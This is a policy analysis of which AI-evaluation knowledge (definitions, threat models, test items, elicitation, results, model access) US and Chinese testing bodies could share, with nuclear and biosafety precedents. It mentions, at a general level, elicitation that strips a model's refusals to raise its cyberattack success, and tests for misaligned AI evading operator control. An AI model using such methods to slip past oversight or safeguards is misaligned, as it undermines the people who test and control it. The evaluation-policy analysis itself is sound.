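# What AI Evaluation Knowledge Rival Governments Can Safely Share

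## What AI testing produces and who would exchange it

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, what it tends to do, or what its developer can prevent it from doing. Developers evaluate their most advanced ("frontier") models before release, and so do a few government bodies, which look mainly for abilities that matter to national security, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, each have reason to care how well the other tests, because a dangerous model released in one country can do harm in both. Each also has reason to fear that explaining its testing will help a competitor. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold talks on advanced AI. In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for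 testing models before release.

"Best practices" could refer to many things. A single evaluation produces definitions, planning documents, software, data and scores, and a rival could do very different things with each. The differences are easiest to see by following one evaluation from start to finish.

### One evaluation from start to finish

In a hypothetical case, a government testing body learns that a company plans to release a new model in six weeks.

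The testers first choose a risk. They settle on cyber misuse, and specifically on the worry that the model would let non-experts carry out attacks on a hospital that now take experts. To test for this, they have to write down what counts as an expert and how much help counts as meaningful. This produces a page or so of definitions.

Next they write a threat model, a description of who could use an AI model to cause which harm, and by what steps. In theirs, four people with ordinary IT skills and a few thousand dollars want to lock a hospital's patient records and demand a ransom. The testers interview people who have cleaned up after real attacks, split the attack into five stages, and mark the two where groups like this usually get stuck. Those marks are the most useful part of the document and the most awkward to share, because they also show what help amateurs need.

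The test items come next. Each is a single task with a scoring rule. In this case, the items are 40 small simulated networks built around the two hard stages, and the model solves one if it retrieves a string of characters hidden on the target machine. Specialists need months to build a set like this, so the body would have started long before this model arrived, and it will want to use the set again. It can't reuse the tasks if they leak into the training data of later models, because the scores would then partly measure memory.

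On a first try, the model solves about 15% of the tasks. It refuses some and goes wrong partway through others. The testers then use elicitation, which means the prompting, tools and training that bring out the most a model can do. They get the company to supply a version that does not refuse, give it a command line and a file for notes, rewrite the instructions, and let it recover from mistakes. With these changes, the model solves 45% of the tasks. An attacker could use the same methods just as effectively, and some of them would interest a rival developer.

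For the full run, they use an evaluation framework, which is software that starts each simulated network, passes the model's commands to it and records what happens. Ten attempts at each of 40 tasks produce 400 transcripts. The same framework could run a chemistry quiz, so its code alone reveals little about hospitals. A transcript of a successful attempt, however, shows step by step how the model broke into the network.

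A model that succeeds in 180 of 400 attempts across 40 tasks scores 45%. If the testers treat all 400 attempts as independent, the usual 95% margin of error is about 5 points either way. But attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together. If the success rates of the 40 tasks have a standard deviation of 35 points, the margin is 1.96 × 35/√40, or about 11 points. Choosing which margin to report requires knowledge of statistics but not of hacking.

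Finally, the testing body writes different reports for different readers. The public learns that the model solved 45% of the tasks, compared with 20% for its predecessor. The company also learns at which stages the model did well and which safeguards failed. The security agencies receive the full results.

### Layers and tiers

Each kind of knowledge that the hospital evaluation used or left behind is a layer.

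| Layer | In the hospital evaluation | Where it arises |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions | The risk category; the meaning of "expert" and "meaningful help" | Choosing the risk |
| Threat models | The five stages, and the two where amateurs fail | Writing the threat model |
| Test items | The 40 simulated networks and their scoring rules | Building the test |
| Elicitation | The instructions and tools that raised 15% to 45% | Eliciting |
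| Software | The evaluation framework | Running |
| Statistics | The method for the margin, and the conventions for reporting it | Scoring |
| Results | The 45%, the score on each task, the 400 transcripts | Running, scoring and reporting |
| Model access | The version that does not refuse | The company's consent, before eliciting |

Model access is the only item in the table that an evaluation requires rather than produces. It is included because a government with good access to a model and competent testers can produce its own results without asking for anyone else's.

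A layer is a kind of knowledge, while a tier is a decision about how widely one particular item may be shared: with the public, with a rival government under conditions, with trusted allies only, or with nobody. Items in the same layer can belong in very different tiers. The 45% and the transcripts are both results, but a body could publish the first and withhold the second. Similarly, a test item built on a software flaw that everyone patched ten years ago is safer to share than one built on a flaw still open today.

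American practice already divides this knowledge into a closed tier and a fairly open one. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a mid-2026 analysis of the agencies on both sides, describes work by the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons. Since April 2024, the NNSA and the national laboratories have assessed models from the developer Anthropic for nuclear and radiological risk in a Top Secret environment. The same collaboration between the NNSA and Anthropic also built classifiers, filters meant to catch dangerous nuclear requests, and the method behind them is being shared with other developers through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum.

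Even definitions, which look like the safest layer in the table, can be sensitive. An executive order of June 2026 set up a classified benchmark to decide which models count as "covered frontier models" for their cyber abilities. According to Asia Society, the worry was that publishing the threshold could reveal something about offensive and defensive cyber operations.

### The testing bodies

The natural American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, which is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. Asia Society says CAISI has more expertise in testing frontier models than any other part of the US government. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI have agreed to let it evaluate their advanced models. The agreements are voluntary, and CAISI cannot license a model or block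 its release.

CAISI's position at home is insecure too. In April 2026 the White House pushed out its new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days into the job. In June, officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publication of its evaluation reports while the administration put the executive order into effect. That order gives national-security agencies the lead on the classified cyber benchmark, in coordination with CAISI, and encourages developers to hand over models for up to 30 days before release. Some of what a Chinese counterpart might want to ask CAISI about is therefore handled by bodies like the National Security Agency, which Asia Society does not regard as a logical participant in the early talks.

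China has no single equivalent. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), launched in February 2025 on the margins of the Paris AI summit, presents itself as China's version of an AI safety institute. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that it was a network of existing institutions centred on Tsinghua University, and that its main job was to represent China abroad. It did not test models itself, but several members did, including the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Their tests ranged from checking for outputs that the government considers harmful to China's image to asking whether a model could advise someone on making dangerous chemicals.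 Singer and colleagues add that the quality of these evaluations was sometimes unclear. Their account dates from June 2025, though Asia Society repeats the main point a year later.

Authority in China lies with the ministries. The Cyberspace Administration of China runs the filing system that generative AI services must clear and requires security assessments from the developers of large models. The industry ministry sets technical standards, and the ministries of public security and state security handle cyber threats and intelligence. The foreign ministry represents China in international AI talks but lacks the technical staff to assess a particular model. Asia Society concludes that Beijing "still lacks a clearly empowered frontier-AI risk evaluator".

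Nothing public from the autumn suggests that Beijing has since filled the gap, though the evidence is indirect. A vice premier in charge of trade negotiations led the Chinese side in September. After that month's summit, Paul Triolo, a China technology specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA, the US government-funded broadcaster, that technical staff for an incident channel might be based in existing safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies. That he left the choice open suggests neither country has an obvious place for them.

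Because of this mismatch, an American official who gives a document to CAISI's Chinese counterpart has to ask which members of that network will read it. One member, the China Center for Information Industry Development, has an arm that works with the military industry, according to Singer and colleagues. A Chinese official has to ask a similar question about CAISI, which Asia Society describes as a bridge between developers and parts of the national-security state.

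### Where official contact stands

The US and Chinese governments held one AI meeting in Geneva in 2024, and the channel lapsed after the change of US president. In May 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing and agreed to launch a new intergovernmental dialogue, which a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman confirmed, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Bessent spoke at the time of a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors.

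The first session of the US-China dialogue on AI took place in September as part of the eighth round of economic and trade consultations, according to a Chinese commerce ministry announcement carried in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent chaired the session, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* from the Taiwanese news site udn. Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported the outcome as a dialogue on AI risks and benefits, a next round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents.

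The two governments' accounts don't quite match. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reported that the US administration called the November talks inaugural, although the commerce ministry had already counted an earlier session as the first. Washington calls the arrangement the Super Intelligence Dialogue, or SI Dialogue. In a statement quoted in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, Beijing said that it "respects" the American wording, but it continued to use the term "artificial intelligence".

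The incident channel, which is separate from an exchange of testing knowledge, would carry news of something that has already gone wrong, such as an AI agent breaking into a system in the other country. Even for this channel, "incident" had not been defined by mid-November. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor, Stephen Wu, asking whether the term would cover a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the line.

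Testing entered the public agenda on 10 November, when Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that he expected the two sides "to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports the remarks, which give no further detail. They could equally describe a discussion of definitions and margins of error or one of elicitation, which would disadvantage the government sharing its knowledge far more.

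Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, days after Washington had tightened its technology restrictions on China. The Chinese readout included a promise of greater cooperation on AI. The US had not published its own account when The Straits Times published *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Bessent later said the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, none of the written statements include that agreement.

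The officials' round was to follow on 27 November, according to udn. Three days before that date, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri proposed for the agenda, in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), that the two sides turn to what developers must do before they release a system. There appears to be no public report that the round took place or that the exchange of best practices Bessent expected has happened.

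Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, argued after the September summit that its limited results may already be close to the most the relationship can accommodate, VOA reported. He said the US is ahead in AI but China is near enough to believe it can catch up, which gives neither side much reason to be generous. Shenzhen fits his view fairly well, since it added warm words and an unwritten understanding but no published text on testing. Still, the two countries' testing bodies may be able to share useful information beyond what their presidents can agree on, especially in layers like statistics, where much of the material is already public. McGuire also thinks talks could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence.

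In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former American officials argue that safety talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. They may well be right, but officials in Beijing can read the same argument, which gives them a reason to be careful about what Chinese laboratories show.

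## How to judge what one item would reveal

An official preparing for talks on testing usually has to decide whether the other government may have a particular document, spreadsheet or piece of code, rather than whether to share "statistics" or "elicitation" as a whole. There appears to be no published method for grading such items one at a time, but three published schemes come close, and together they provide most of a workable procedure.

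### Four risks of cooperating with a rival

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes four ways in which joint work on AI safety could go wrong for a country. It might advance the global frontier, making AI everywhere more capable, including in harmful ways. It might give the rival a differential advantage, a gain relative to the country that shares. It might expose sensitive information about something other than AI. For example, researchers estimating what AI hackers could do to a country's digital infrastructure may need to know that infrastructure in depth. And it might give the rival an opening to do harm, such as planting a backdoor in software that both sides use.

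They then rate four areas of research against these risks. Verification means technical ways of checking claims about an AI system, such as a claim about how much computing power went into training it. Protocols are written procedures and best practices. Infrastructure covers shared computers and software, and evaluations are the tests themselves.

| Area | Advances the frontier | Differential advantage | Exposes other sensitive information | Opening to do harm |
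|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal/moderate | Minimal/moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal/moderate | Minimal/moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal/moderate | Minimal/moderate | Moderate | Minimal/moderate |

Protocols reveal the least because they mostly consist of what both sides already know. Verification reveals little more, since the parties can limit it to claims that both have already seen. Evaluations reveal more because they are designed to find out something new about a model, and their methods have other uses. For example, telling a model to think step by step raises its scores on many tasks, and some developers have since made this a standing instruction for their reasoning models. A good test of a dangerous ability also lets anyone trying to build that ability measure their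 progress. Tests in biology or cyber security contain specialist knowledge that a government may want to keep secret, and joint testing may give the rival access to the model itself.

Bucknall and colleagues don't conclude that rivals should avoid working together on evaluations. They leave the benefits of cooperation for others to assess, so their table covers only one side of the decision.

A bigger difficulty for an official is that the ratings apply to whole areas rather than single items. Infrastructure gets the worst ratings, yet the paper says that general evaluation software, such as UK AISI's Inspect, probably does not expose sensitive information. The paper says much the same about testing whether a model produces false or biased content. Bessent's phrase, "best practices for evaluating and testing", covers both the safest area in the table and one of the riskier ones.

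### Two schemes for sorting information

Thurnherr (2025) uses narrower categories in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*. She wrote for the British and American AI safety institutes (AISIs), which had to decide what to share with a new international network of similar bodies, most of which had less access to leading developers. An institute using her decision chart first asks whether sharing the item would build trust, build capacity or help the institutes agree. If so, it asks whether the item contains sensitive or proprietary information, and whether a leak could advance capabilities research or raise national security risks. The institute shares the item if the answers are clearly no and withholds it if they are clearly yes, although it might still share the item bilaterally with a trusted ally. Doubtful cases depend on domestic priorities.

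The chart sorts information into three classes. "No Brainers" include evaluation standards, risk management standards, evaluation software, definitions of an AI incident and lessons about running an institute. The "Gray Area" includes detailed evaluation methods, unfinished research, capability forecasts and many test results. "High Trust" information includes access to unreleased models, their trained parameters and reports of cyber incidents at AI companies. Results from pre-release tests are High Trust until the model is released and Gray Area afterwards.

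The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* describes a scheme the Forum's member companies discussed for reporting tests of biological risk. The public tier includes the research question, the general method, the headline findings and the study's limitations. Trusted networks of experts and agencies may also see full threat models and in-depth methods. Specific weaknesses in a model and private datasets go only to people who need them to act.

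The Forum marks about half the items on its list as dependent on the result, which neither of the other schemes does systematically. For example, naming the model under test is normally good practice, but if the test finds an exploitable weakness, publishing the name would help attackers choose which model to use. The name may then have to stay private, unless the model is already publicly available. Some experts also want more openness when a developer claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability, because outsiders need to check the claim and the tests have presumably found little to misuse. A government that decided what to share based on the result could promise a category of results in advance, but not a fixed package, and would have to reserve the right to withhold what it found.

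### What changes when the recipient is a rival

In all three schemes, general standards and procedures are the most openly shared, and more detailed information calls for more caution. Elicitation methods are hard to classify in each scheme. Many experts the Frontier Model Forum consulted wanted to publish them, but there was too little agreement to put them in the public tier.

The two schemes treat results differently. The Forum would normally publish headline scores, whereas Thurnherr treats even results from released models as a Gray Area, partly because an offended developer might stop cooperating. The Forum worries mainly about someone who wants to make a biological weapon. Thurnherr shares that worry but is also concerned about competing states and companies that could withdraw access. Because the schemes address different threats, an official can't simply copy a tier from either list.

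Thurnherr's chart also depends heavily on what would happen if an item leaked. An item shared among friendly institutes might leak, but sharing it with a rival gives it directly to the reader the sharer was worried about. The sharer should therefore assess the harm as though the leak had already occurred.

Some information may be safe to give Beijing but not to publish, because criminals and governments are dangerous in different ways. It belongs in a tier between the public and trusted allies. Suppose American testers find a prompt that gets a Chinese company's model to explain how to culture a dangerous pathogen. Publishing the prompt would help anyone who wanted the explanation. Giving it privately to the Chinese government might get the weakness fixed, and would probably teach that government's own biologists little. The Forum would limit such a finding to those with a reason to act on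 it, which in this case includes the Chinese government.

A government must also consider what the item reveals about its own AI. The risk of exposing sensitive information that Bucknall and colleagues describe concerns other strategic technologies, so it doesn't quite cover this. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024), a guide to unofficial talks between the two countries, calls the problem "unintended capabilities disclosure". A rival that learns how good a country's AI is at cyber defence can invest in better attacks or compete in some other way. If it learns that the AI in critical infrastructure is fragile, it knows where to strike. It may also act more boldly once it is less uncertain about what it faces.

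Governments sometimes disclose this kind of information deliberately, however. *The Closing Window* (2026), which is about how governments could keep the ability to restrain AI development, recommends that the US and China exchange updates on their internal AI capabilities so that each can judge whether the other is close to building something catastrophic. It is uncertain whether such knowledge calms a race. Guest and Williams compare a model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, in which more disclosure makes a race more dangerous, with a later one by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, in which more disclosure increases the danger only when a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning. For grading, it matters most whether the government meant to reveal the information and is getting something similar back.

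### What is already public, and what a mistake would cost

Two further tests appear in these schemes only in passing, and they deserve more weight.

One test is whether the item is already public. If anyone can download it at the same level of detail, sharing it transfers no new content. The Frontier Model Forum applies this to public benchmarks, whose methods and results it would report in full. But official confirmation can itself be informative. Researchers have published many prompting techniques, and a note from CAISI naming the three it relies on would save the reader a lot of trial and error.

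The other test is how far the sharer can undo the disclosure. Nobody can make the other side forget a document, but some mistakes do much more lasting harm than others. A government can cut off access to a model tomorrow, although it can't recover what the other side has already learned. It can replace leaked test items after some months of specialist work. A leaked weakness in a model loses most of its value once the developer fixes it, which is why the Forum would allow wider release after a fix, or after a set period such as 12 months. A general method for getting more out of any model doesn't lose its value in this way. Thurnherr briefly raises a related problem, which is that an author may find a shared strategy harder to correct once several institutes have adopted it.

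When a government is unsure whether an item is safe to share, there is a good case for starting with a less detailed version, because it can add details later but can't take them back. It still shouldn't wait indefinitely, since a warning that arrives in six months is useless if a dangerous model is due out next month.

### Mosaic inference

Some secrets escape without appearing in any single document. Mosaic inference means learning something sensitive by combining items that are each harmless alone.

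In the hospital evaluation, the testing body publishes a score of 45%. A separate note on methods mentions that the tasks are split evenly between the two hard stages of the attack. Months later, an official reassures a conference that the model still fails 90% of the time at the later stage. Each statement looks harmless alone, but together they let a careful reader work out something nobody decided to disclose. If the two stages average 45% and the model succeeds at the later one 10% of the time, it must succeed at the earlier one 80% of the time.

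Guest and Williams point out that people may struggle to discuss which research areas a country is investing in without revealing something about its capabilities. The choice of tests can reveal just as much, because a list of what a ministry tests for is a fair guide to what it uses AI for. According to *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (2026), states have strategic reasons to conceal the tasks and evaluation standards in their diplomatic, intelligence and security work.

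The practical defence is to keep a record of everything that has gone to the other side and grade each new item together with that record. The record will always be incomplete, because companies and academics publish too. But almost any item could in principle combine with another to reveal something, so an official who takes this argument literally will never share anything. A reasonable rule is that anyone who objects on these grounds must say what sensitive conclusion the rival would reach, and from which items.

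### Grading one document

Put together, these considerations give a procedure of seven steps.

1. Describe the exact version of the item and who will read it.
2. State what the sharer gains if the other side has it.
3. Check whether the same content is already public at the same level of detail.
4. Grade the four risks as low, moderate or high. Under "other sensitive information", include company secrets and whatever the item shows about the sharer's own AI.
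5. Look for sensitive conclusions that the recipient could draw by combining the item with what it already has.
6. Estimate what it would cost to repair the damage if the grades are wrong.
7. Assign a tier. If the result is too restrictive to be useful, remove some detail and start again.

A high grade for any one risk is enough to keep an item from a rival, even if the other grades are low, because an item that is unlikely to help the rival's developers could still endanger a hospital. A moderate grade calls for sharing the item under conditions or in less detail, unless a mistake would be easy to repair.

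Exactness matters in the first step because a label like "information about safeguards" can cover both harmless and dangerous levels of detail. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) illustrates this with the safeguards that developers show to outside testers. A company might only list the kinds of safeguard it has, or it might also share the thresholds of its filters and the trained parameters of its classifiers, which would help an attacker get past them.

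Suppose the Chinese testing institute CAICT has asked an American testing body for its four-page note on contamination, the leaking of test items into training data. The note describes how the testers rewrite each task with new names and numbers but the same difficulty, then compare a model's scores on the two versions. If the model solves 45% of the original tasks and only 30% of the rewritten ones, the originals were probably in its training data. The note also gives the body's threshold for investigating, a gap above 10 points, and includes three pairs of tasks from the hospital set as examples.

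The benefit is fairly clear, because American officials would want to know that a worrying score reported by a Chinese body reflects ability rather than memory. The general idea is public in the research literature, but the 10-point threshold and the three pairs are not.

The note doesn't advance the frontier, since learning that a score is inflated doesn't improve the model. Differential advantage is also low, because Chinese developers could use the method to clean up their own tests, but this would help them measure progress only a little better. Exposure of other sensitive information is high, because the three pairs show in detail how the US government tests for attacks on hospitals. The opportunity to do harm is moderate, because a developer who knew the threshold could train its model on rewritten tasks until the gap fell to 9 points.

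The pairs also pose a risk of mosaic inference. If all three come from the same stage of the attack, a reader can combine them with the public description of the evaluation to guess where amateurs get stuck. The body could easily replace three of the 40 tasks in the test set, but it couldn't take back the hint about the attack.

The note fails as written. It would pass if it left out the threshold and replaced the three pairs with an invented pair of school arithmetic problems. Every grade would then be low, and CAICT would still get the method. The body could even publish the revised note, as will often be the case with items that pass easily. A meeting is still useful, mainly because the recipients can ask questions. The answers also need grading, preferably before anyone gives them.

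### Starting grades for each layer

The same steps give a rough starting grade for each layer. When the layers are graded separately, elicitation should carry a higher risk of differential advantage than Bucknall and colleagues give to evaluations as a whole, and statistics a lower one. These grades are judgements about a typical item from each layer, and some items will deserve a different grade.

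| Layer | Advances the frontier | Differential advantage | Other sensitive information | Opening to do harm | Repairing a mistake | Starting tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions | Low | Low | Low, unless a threshold is classified | Low | Easy to revise | Public |
| Statistics | Low | Low | Low | Low | Little to repair | Public |
| Software | Low | Low to moderate | Low for general code | Moderate, through tampering | Fixes are possible, but copies remain | Public for general code |
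| Aggregate results | Low | Low to moderate | Moderate | Low | Sensitivity fades as newer models appear | Public or rival, depending on the result |
| Transcripts | Moderate | Moderate to high | High | High | Hard | Allies or nobody |
| Threat models | Low | Low | High | High | Hard | Allies |
| Test items | Low to moderate | Moderate | High in security fields | Moderate to high | Months of work | Allies or nobody |
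| Elicitation | Moderate | High | Moderate | High | Hard | Allies |
| Model access | Low to moderate | High if deep | High if deep | High if deep | Access can end, but knowledge stays | Nobody, except for limited access under conditions |

A Chinese official could use the same table but would fill in some cells differently. If American testers have better methods, Chinese testers have less to lose by explaining theirs, though they may risk more by revealing their government's concerns and the limits of their testing. Sharing a test for content that Beijing considers harmful would show which subjects worry its censors. A frank account of what Chinese testers can't yet measure would reveal the kind of vulnerability that the former American officials quoted by Chow hope to learn about.

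### Where to draw the line

People who favour some exchange disagree about how technical it should be. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026), who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces the risks from its own models for its own security, whatever the other does. Exchanges help each side test better and see how seriously the other takes the problem. He thinks officials who discuss a risk in detail can usually tell whether their counterparts have worked on it, so his proposal does not ask either government to trust the other's promises.

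Sheehan would include approaches to testing for dangerous abilities, such as discovering new pathogens or evading a human operator's control. As a rule of thumb, he suggests that Americans should probably want even their adversaries to adopt a technique that makes a model "25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable." If direct technical exchange looks too risky, he would discuss broader approaches to testing instead.

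*How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from the American research organisation RAND, is more cautious. It also supports engagement, partly because earlier contact between experts helped the US share with the Soviet Union Permissive Action Links, devices that guard against unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. But it considers governance topics safer, such as risk management, incident reporting and the "red lines" at which a model's abilities should cause alarm. The US could learn from China on some of these, since China's AI regulations already require forms of incident reporting.

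RAND objects to technical topics because safety techniques often have a second use. Training a model on human ratings can make it follow either democratic values or Communist Party ideology. Research into how models work internally has inspired more efficient designs, which would help Chinese developers who are short of advanced chips. Evaluations carry the same risk, because a developer could use a test of cyberattack skills to train a model in those skills.

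Better safety techniques may also encourage a country to take more risks, for instance by putting AI that is somewhat safer but still unreliable into military systems. This is a serious problem for Sheehan's ratio. If a technique cuts the risk of each use by 25%, but the country then uses the system more than a third more often, total risk goes up. Sheehan's percentages are only illustrative, and no one knows how to measure safety and capability on a common scale. A 2% gain in capability also means something different if it comes entirely in cyberattack.

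However, the seatbelt argument is weaker against sharing tests than against sharing training methods. A test doesn't make a model more reliable, and it may well show that the model is too unreliable to use. The danger is that a model passes a bad test and officials then trust it more than they should, which is a reason to help a rival test its models well.

Supporters of exchange can also reply that China's researchers will discover most of these techniques anyway. RAND partly agrees but answers that even a few months' lead could matter, especially if AI progress speeds up. That seems right for a powerful elicitation method, but it is much less persuasive for a formula in a statistics textbook, where there is no lead to lose.

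Whether a topic is technical is a poor guide to whether it is safe to share. Margins of error are technical but almost harmless, while the threshold in the American classified cyber benchmark is a governance matter that Washington keeps secret. Sheehan's question about the balance of safety and capability is a better test for a single item, even though the answer will be a judgement rather than a ratio. When officials can't agree on that judgement, they can sensibly limit themselves to RAND's governance topics, which are close to the "broader approaches" that Sheehan himself falls back on.

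Guest and Williams instead rate some technical testing topics as lower-risk than others. The lower-risk topics include technical details of tests for abilities that could help a misaligned AI system, one with aims its developers did not intend, evade oversight. Neither government has much use for a model that escapes its operators' control, so a rival could exploit these details less than those of a pathogen-design test. But the elicitation methods in an oversight-evasion test might work just as well on other abilities, so they would need to be graded separately.

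## What nuclear and biosafety exchanges shared and withheld

Rival governments have made similar decisions before about what to share on nuclear weapons and dangerous pathogens. Several of those exchanges are old enough that we can see the results, so we can check whether an official who followed the grading procedure at the time would have made a decision that looks sensible now.

### A lock that was easy to describe

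A Permissive Action Link (PAL) is a lock that stops a nuclear weapon from detonating until someone enters the right code. The US began fitting PALs in the early 1960s, partly because it kept weapons on allied bases in Europe and worried about who might get hold of them. As Bucknall and colleagues recount, it also shared the basic designs with the Soviet Union, since accidental escalation would have harmed both countries. Some of the disclosure was public, including a December 1962 speech at the University of Michigan in which the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, discussed such devices. The *Journal of Conflict Resolution* printed the speech the following year. The US did not share its codes or warhead designs.

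The political scientist Jeffrey Ding explains in *Keep your enemies safer* (2024) why this was possible. The early PAL was essentially a combination lock added to a weapon, and a competent engineer could build one from a short description. Later versions used coded electronics deep inside the warhead, so that a thief couldn't simply bypass them. Explaining how to build one reveals a good deal about the warhead. It also takes long conversations between specialists, because much of the skill isn't written down, and these give both sides more chances to say too much. Ding concludes that rivals transfer complex safety technology only when their experts already trust each other. RAND relies on the same point in its case for engaging China on AI.

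The early PAL passes the grading procedure easily. A lock doesn't make a bomb more powerful, the Soviet Union already had bombs, and a description of the lock reveals little about the weapon it secures. Knowing how the lock worked might have helped someone trying to defeat it, but they would still have needed the code.

China later asked for the same help and didn't get it. Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory in the United States, describes the request in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026). His predecessor Harold Agnew visited China's nuclear test site in 1982 as a private citizen and carried a request for PAL technology back to Washington. The Energy Department refused, saying the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty did not allow it. Agnew thought this very short-sighted. By 1994 Hecker's laboratory suspected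 that Russia had helped China with PALs instead.

Under the procedure, the refusal seems too broad. A current American PAL would have failed because of what it revealed about warheads. But the last step is to remove detail and try again, and the US had an older version that Moscow had known about for 20 years. It's hard to say whether Chinese engineers in 1982 would have found that version useful.

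### Measuring an explosion without learning about the bomb

The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 is the closest nuclear parallel to an exchange on AI testing because it involved a measurement method. The United States and the Soviet Union had signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in 1974, limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but they disagreed for more than a decade about how to check the limit. According to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*, specialists from both countries' weapons laboratories joined the diplomats in Geneva in 1987, and the governments agreed to settle the disagreement by experiment.

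The Los Angeles Times (1987) reported that the Soviet Union preferred seismic measurement, which estimates an explosion's size, or yield, from how much the ground shakes. The same shaking can come from explosions of different yields in different kinds of rock. The Americans preferred CORRTEX, in which technicians lower an electrical cable into the ground close to the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and an instrument tracks how quickly the cable gets shorter. Analysts can work out the yield from the speed of the shock.

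CORRTEX equipment was so close to the exploding weapon that it might pick up signals about the weapon's design as well as its yield. The two sides therefore had to restrict what the equipment could record. An index of Energy Department records at the National Archives lists documents on an "anti-intrusive device" and on the experiment's "anti-intrusiveness measures".

The Americans shipped their equipment to the Soviet site at Semipalatinsk, and a photograph in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *JVE at Nevada Test Site* shows air force crews tying down 130,000 pounds of it. The first explosion took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and the second at Semipalatinsk on 14 September, with teams from both countries measuring each. In a press statement kept by the Reagan Library (1988), the White House said the experiments had shown that CORRTEX was effective and nonintrusive. It issued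 the statement on the day of the second test and argued in it that the Soviet Union should now be able to accept the method, so the statement is more advocacy than a finding. Both countries' ratification of the treaty in 1990 is better evidence.

Under the procedure, the risk to other sensitive information would have been high without the protective measures and perhaps moderate with them. A moderate rating means sharing under conditions, which is roughly what the two governments did. There appears to be no public evidence that either side learned a design secret from the experiment. It also helped that neither side gained much ability, since each had been measuring its own explosions for decades.

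Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, thought the main result was the chance to talk to American nuclear physicists. This fits Ding's argument, and the two countries' laboratories later worked together through the 1990s.

### The US–China laboratory exchanges

American laboratory directors hoped to build something similar with China. Hecker gives the fullest account of the attempt. He ran Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997 and championed the exchanges, so he isn't neutral, but he is frank about what went wrong.

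In October 1994 Hecker took four colleagues to Mianyang in Sichuan, the main site of the China Academy of Engineering Physics (CAEP), which designs China's nuclear warheads. Their hosts listed eight areas for joint work, from lasers and shock-wave physics to safeguarding nuclear materials. He recommended four to Washington: basic science, converting defence work to civilian uses, nonproliferation, and the safety of nuclear weapons.

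Weapon safety was the most valuable of these and the most sensitive. The Los Alamos scientists believed that Chinese warheads were not "one-point safe", meaning that an accident that set off the conventional explosive at a single point might cause a nuclear explosion. One-point safety depends on warhead design, so nobody could have discussed it in depth without discussing design.

The State Department limited the early work to nonproliferation and nuclear safeguards, and a committee of representatives from six government bodies oversaw the laboratories' contacts. The approved topics included protecting and accounting for nuclear materials, checking compliance with agreements, export control, and energy and the environment, but not weapon safety or most of the basic science that interested the Chinese weapons scientists. On the Chinese side, CAEP's director could approve scientific collaboration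 himself, but contacts with foreign officials had to go through the defence science commission. Yang Fujia, the physicist who arranged many of the visits, advised Hecker to come either as a scientist or as an official, with "no mixing".

Both governments also withheld access or information outside the formal programme. Chinese hosts had shown Americans their test site in 1990, but when a Chinese delegation asked to see the Nevada site in 1994, the Energy Department refused. During the week that Hecker's group spent in Mianyang, China tested a design for its next generation of warheads without telling them.

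Joint projects began in 1997. The most important was a week-long demonstration in Beijing in June 1998, which showed Chinese officials how to combine several technologies into one system for protecting nuclear material. By March 1999 the programme was collapsing.

The cause was a leak that no one has publicly traced to the exchanges. In 1995 a Chinese informant walked into a CIA office in Taiwan with evidence that China had detailed information on the W88, an advanced American warhead. A House committee led by Christopher Cox concluded that China had stolen warhead secrets, and in March 1999 the *New York Times* reported a breach at Los Alamos. The joint projects started two years after the informant appeared, so they can't have been the source of his material, but the dates alone don't rule out earlier laboratory visits.

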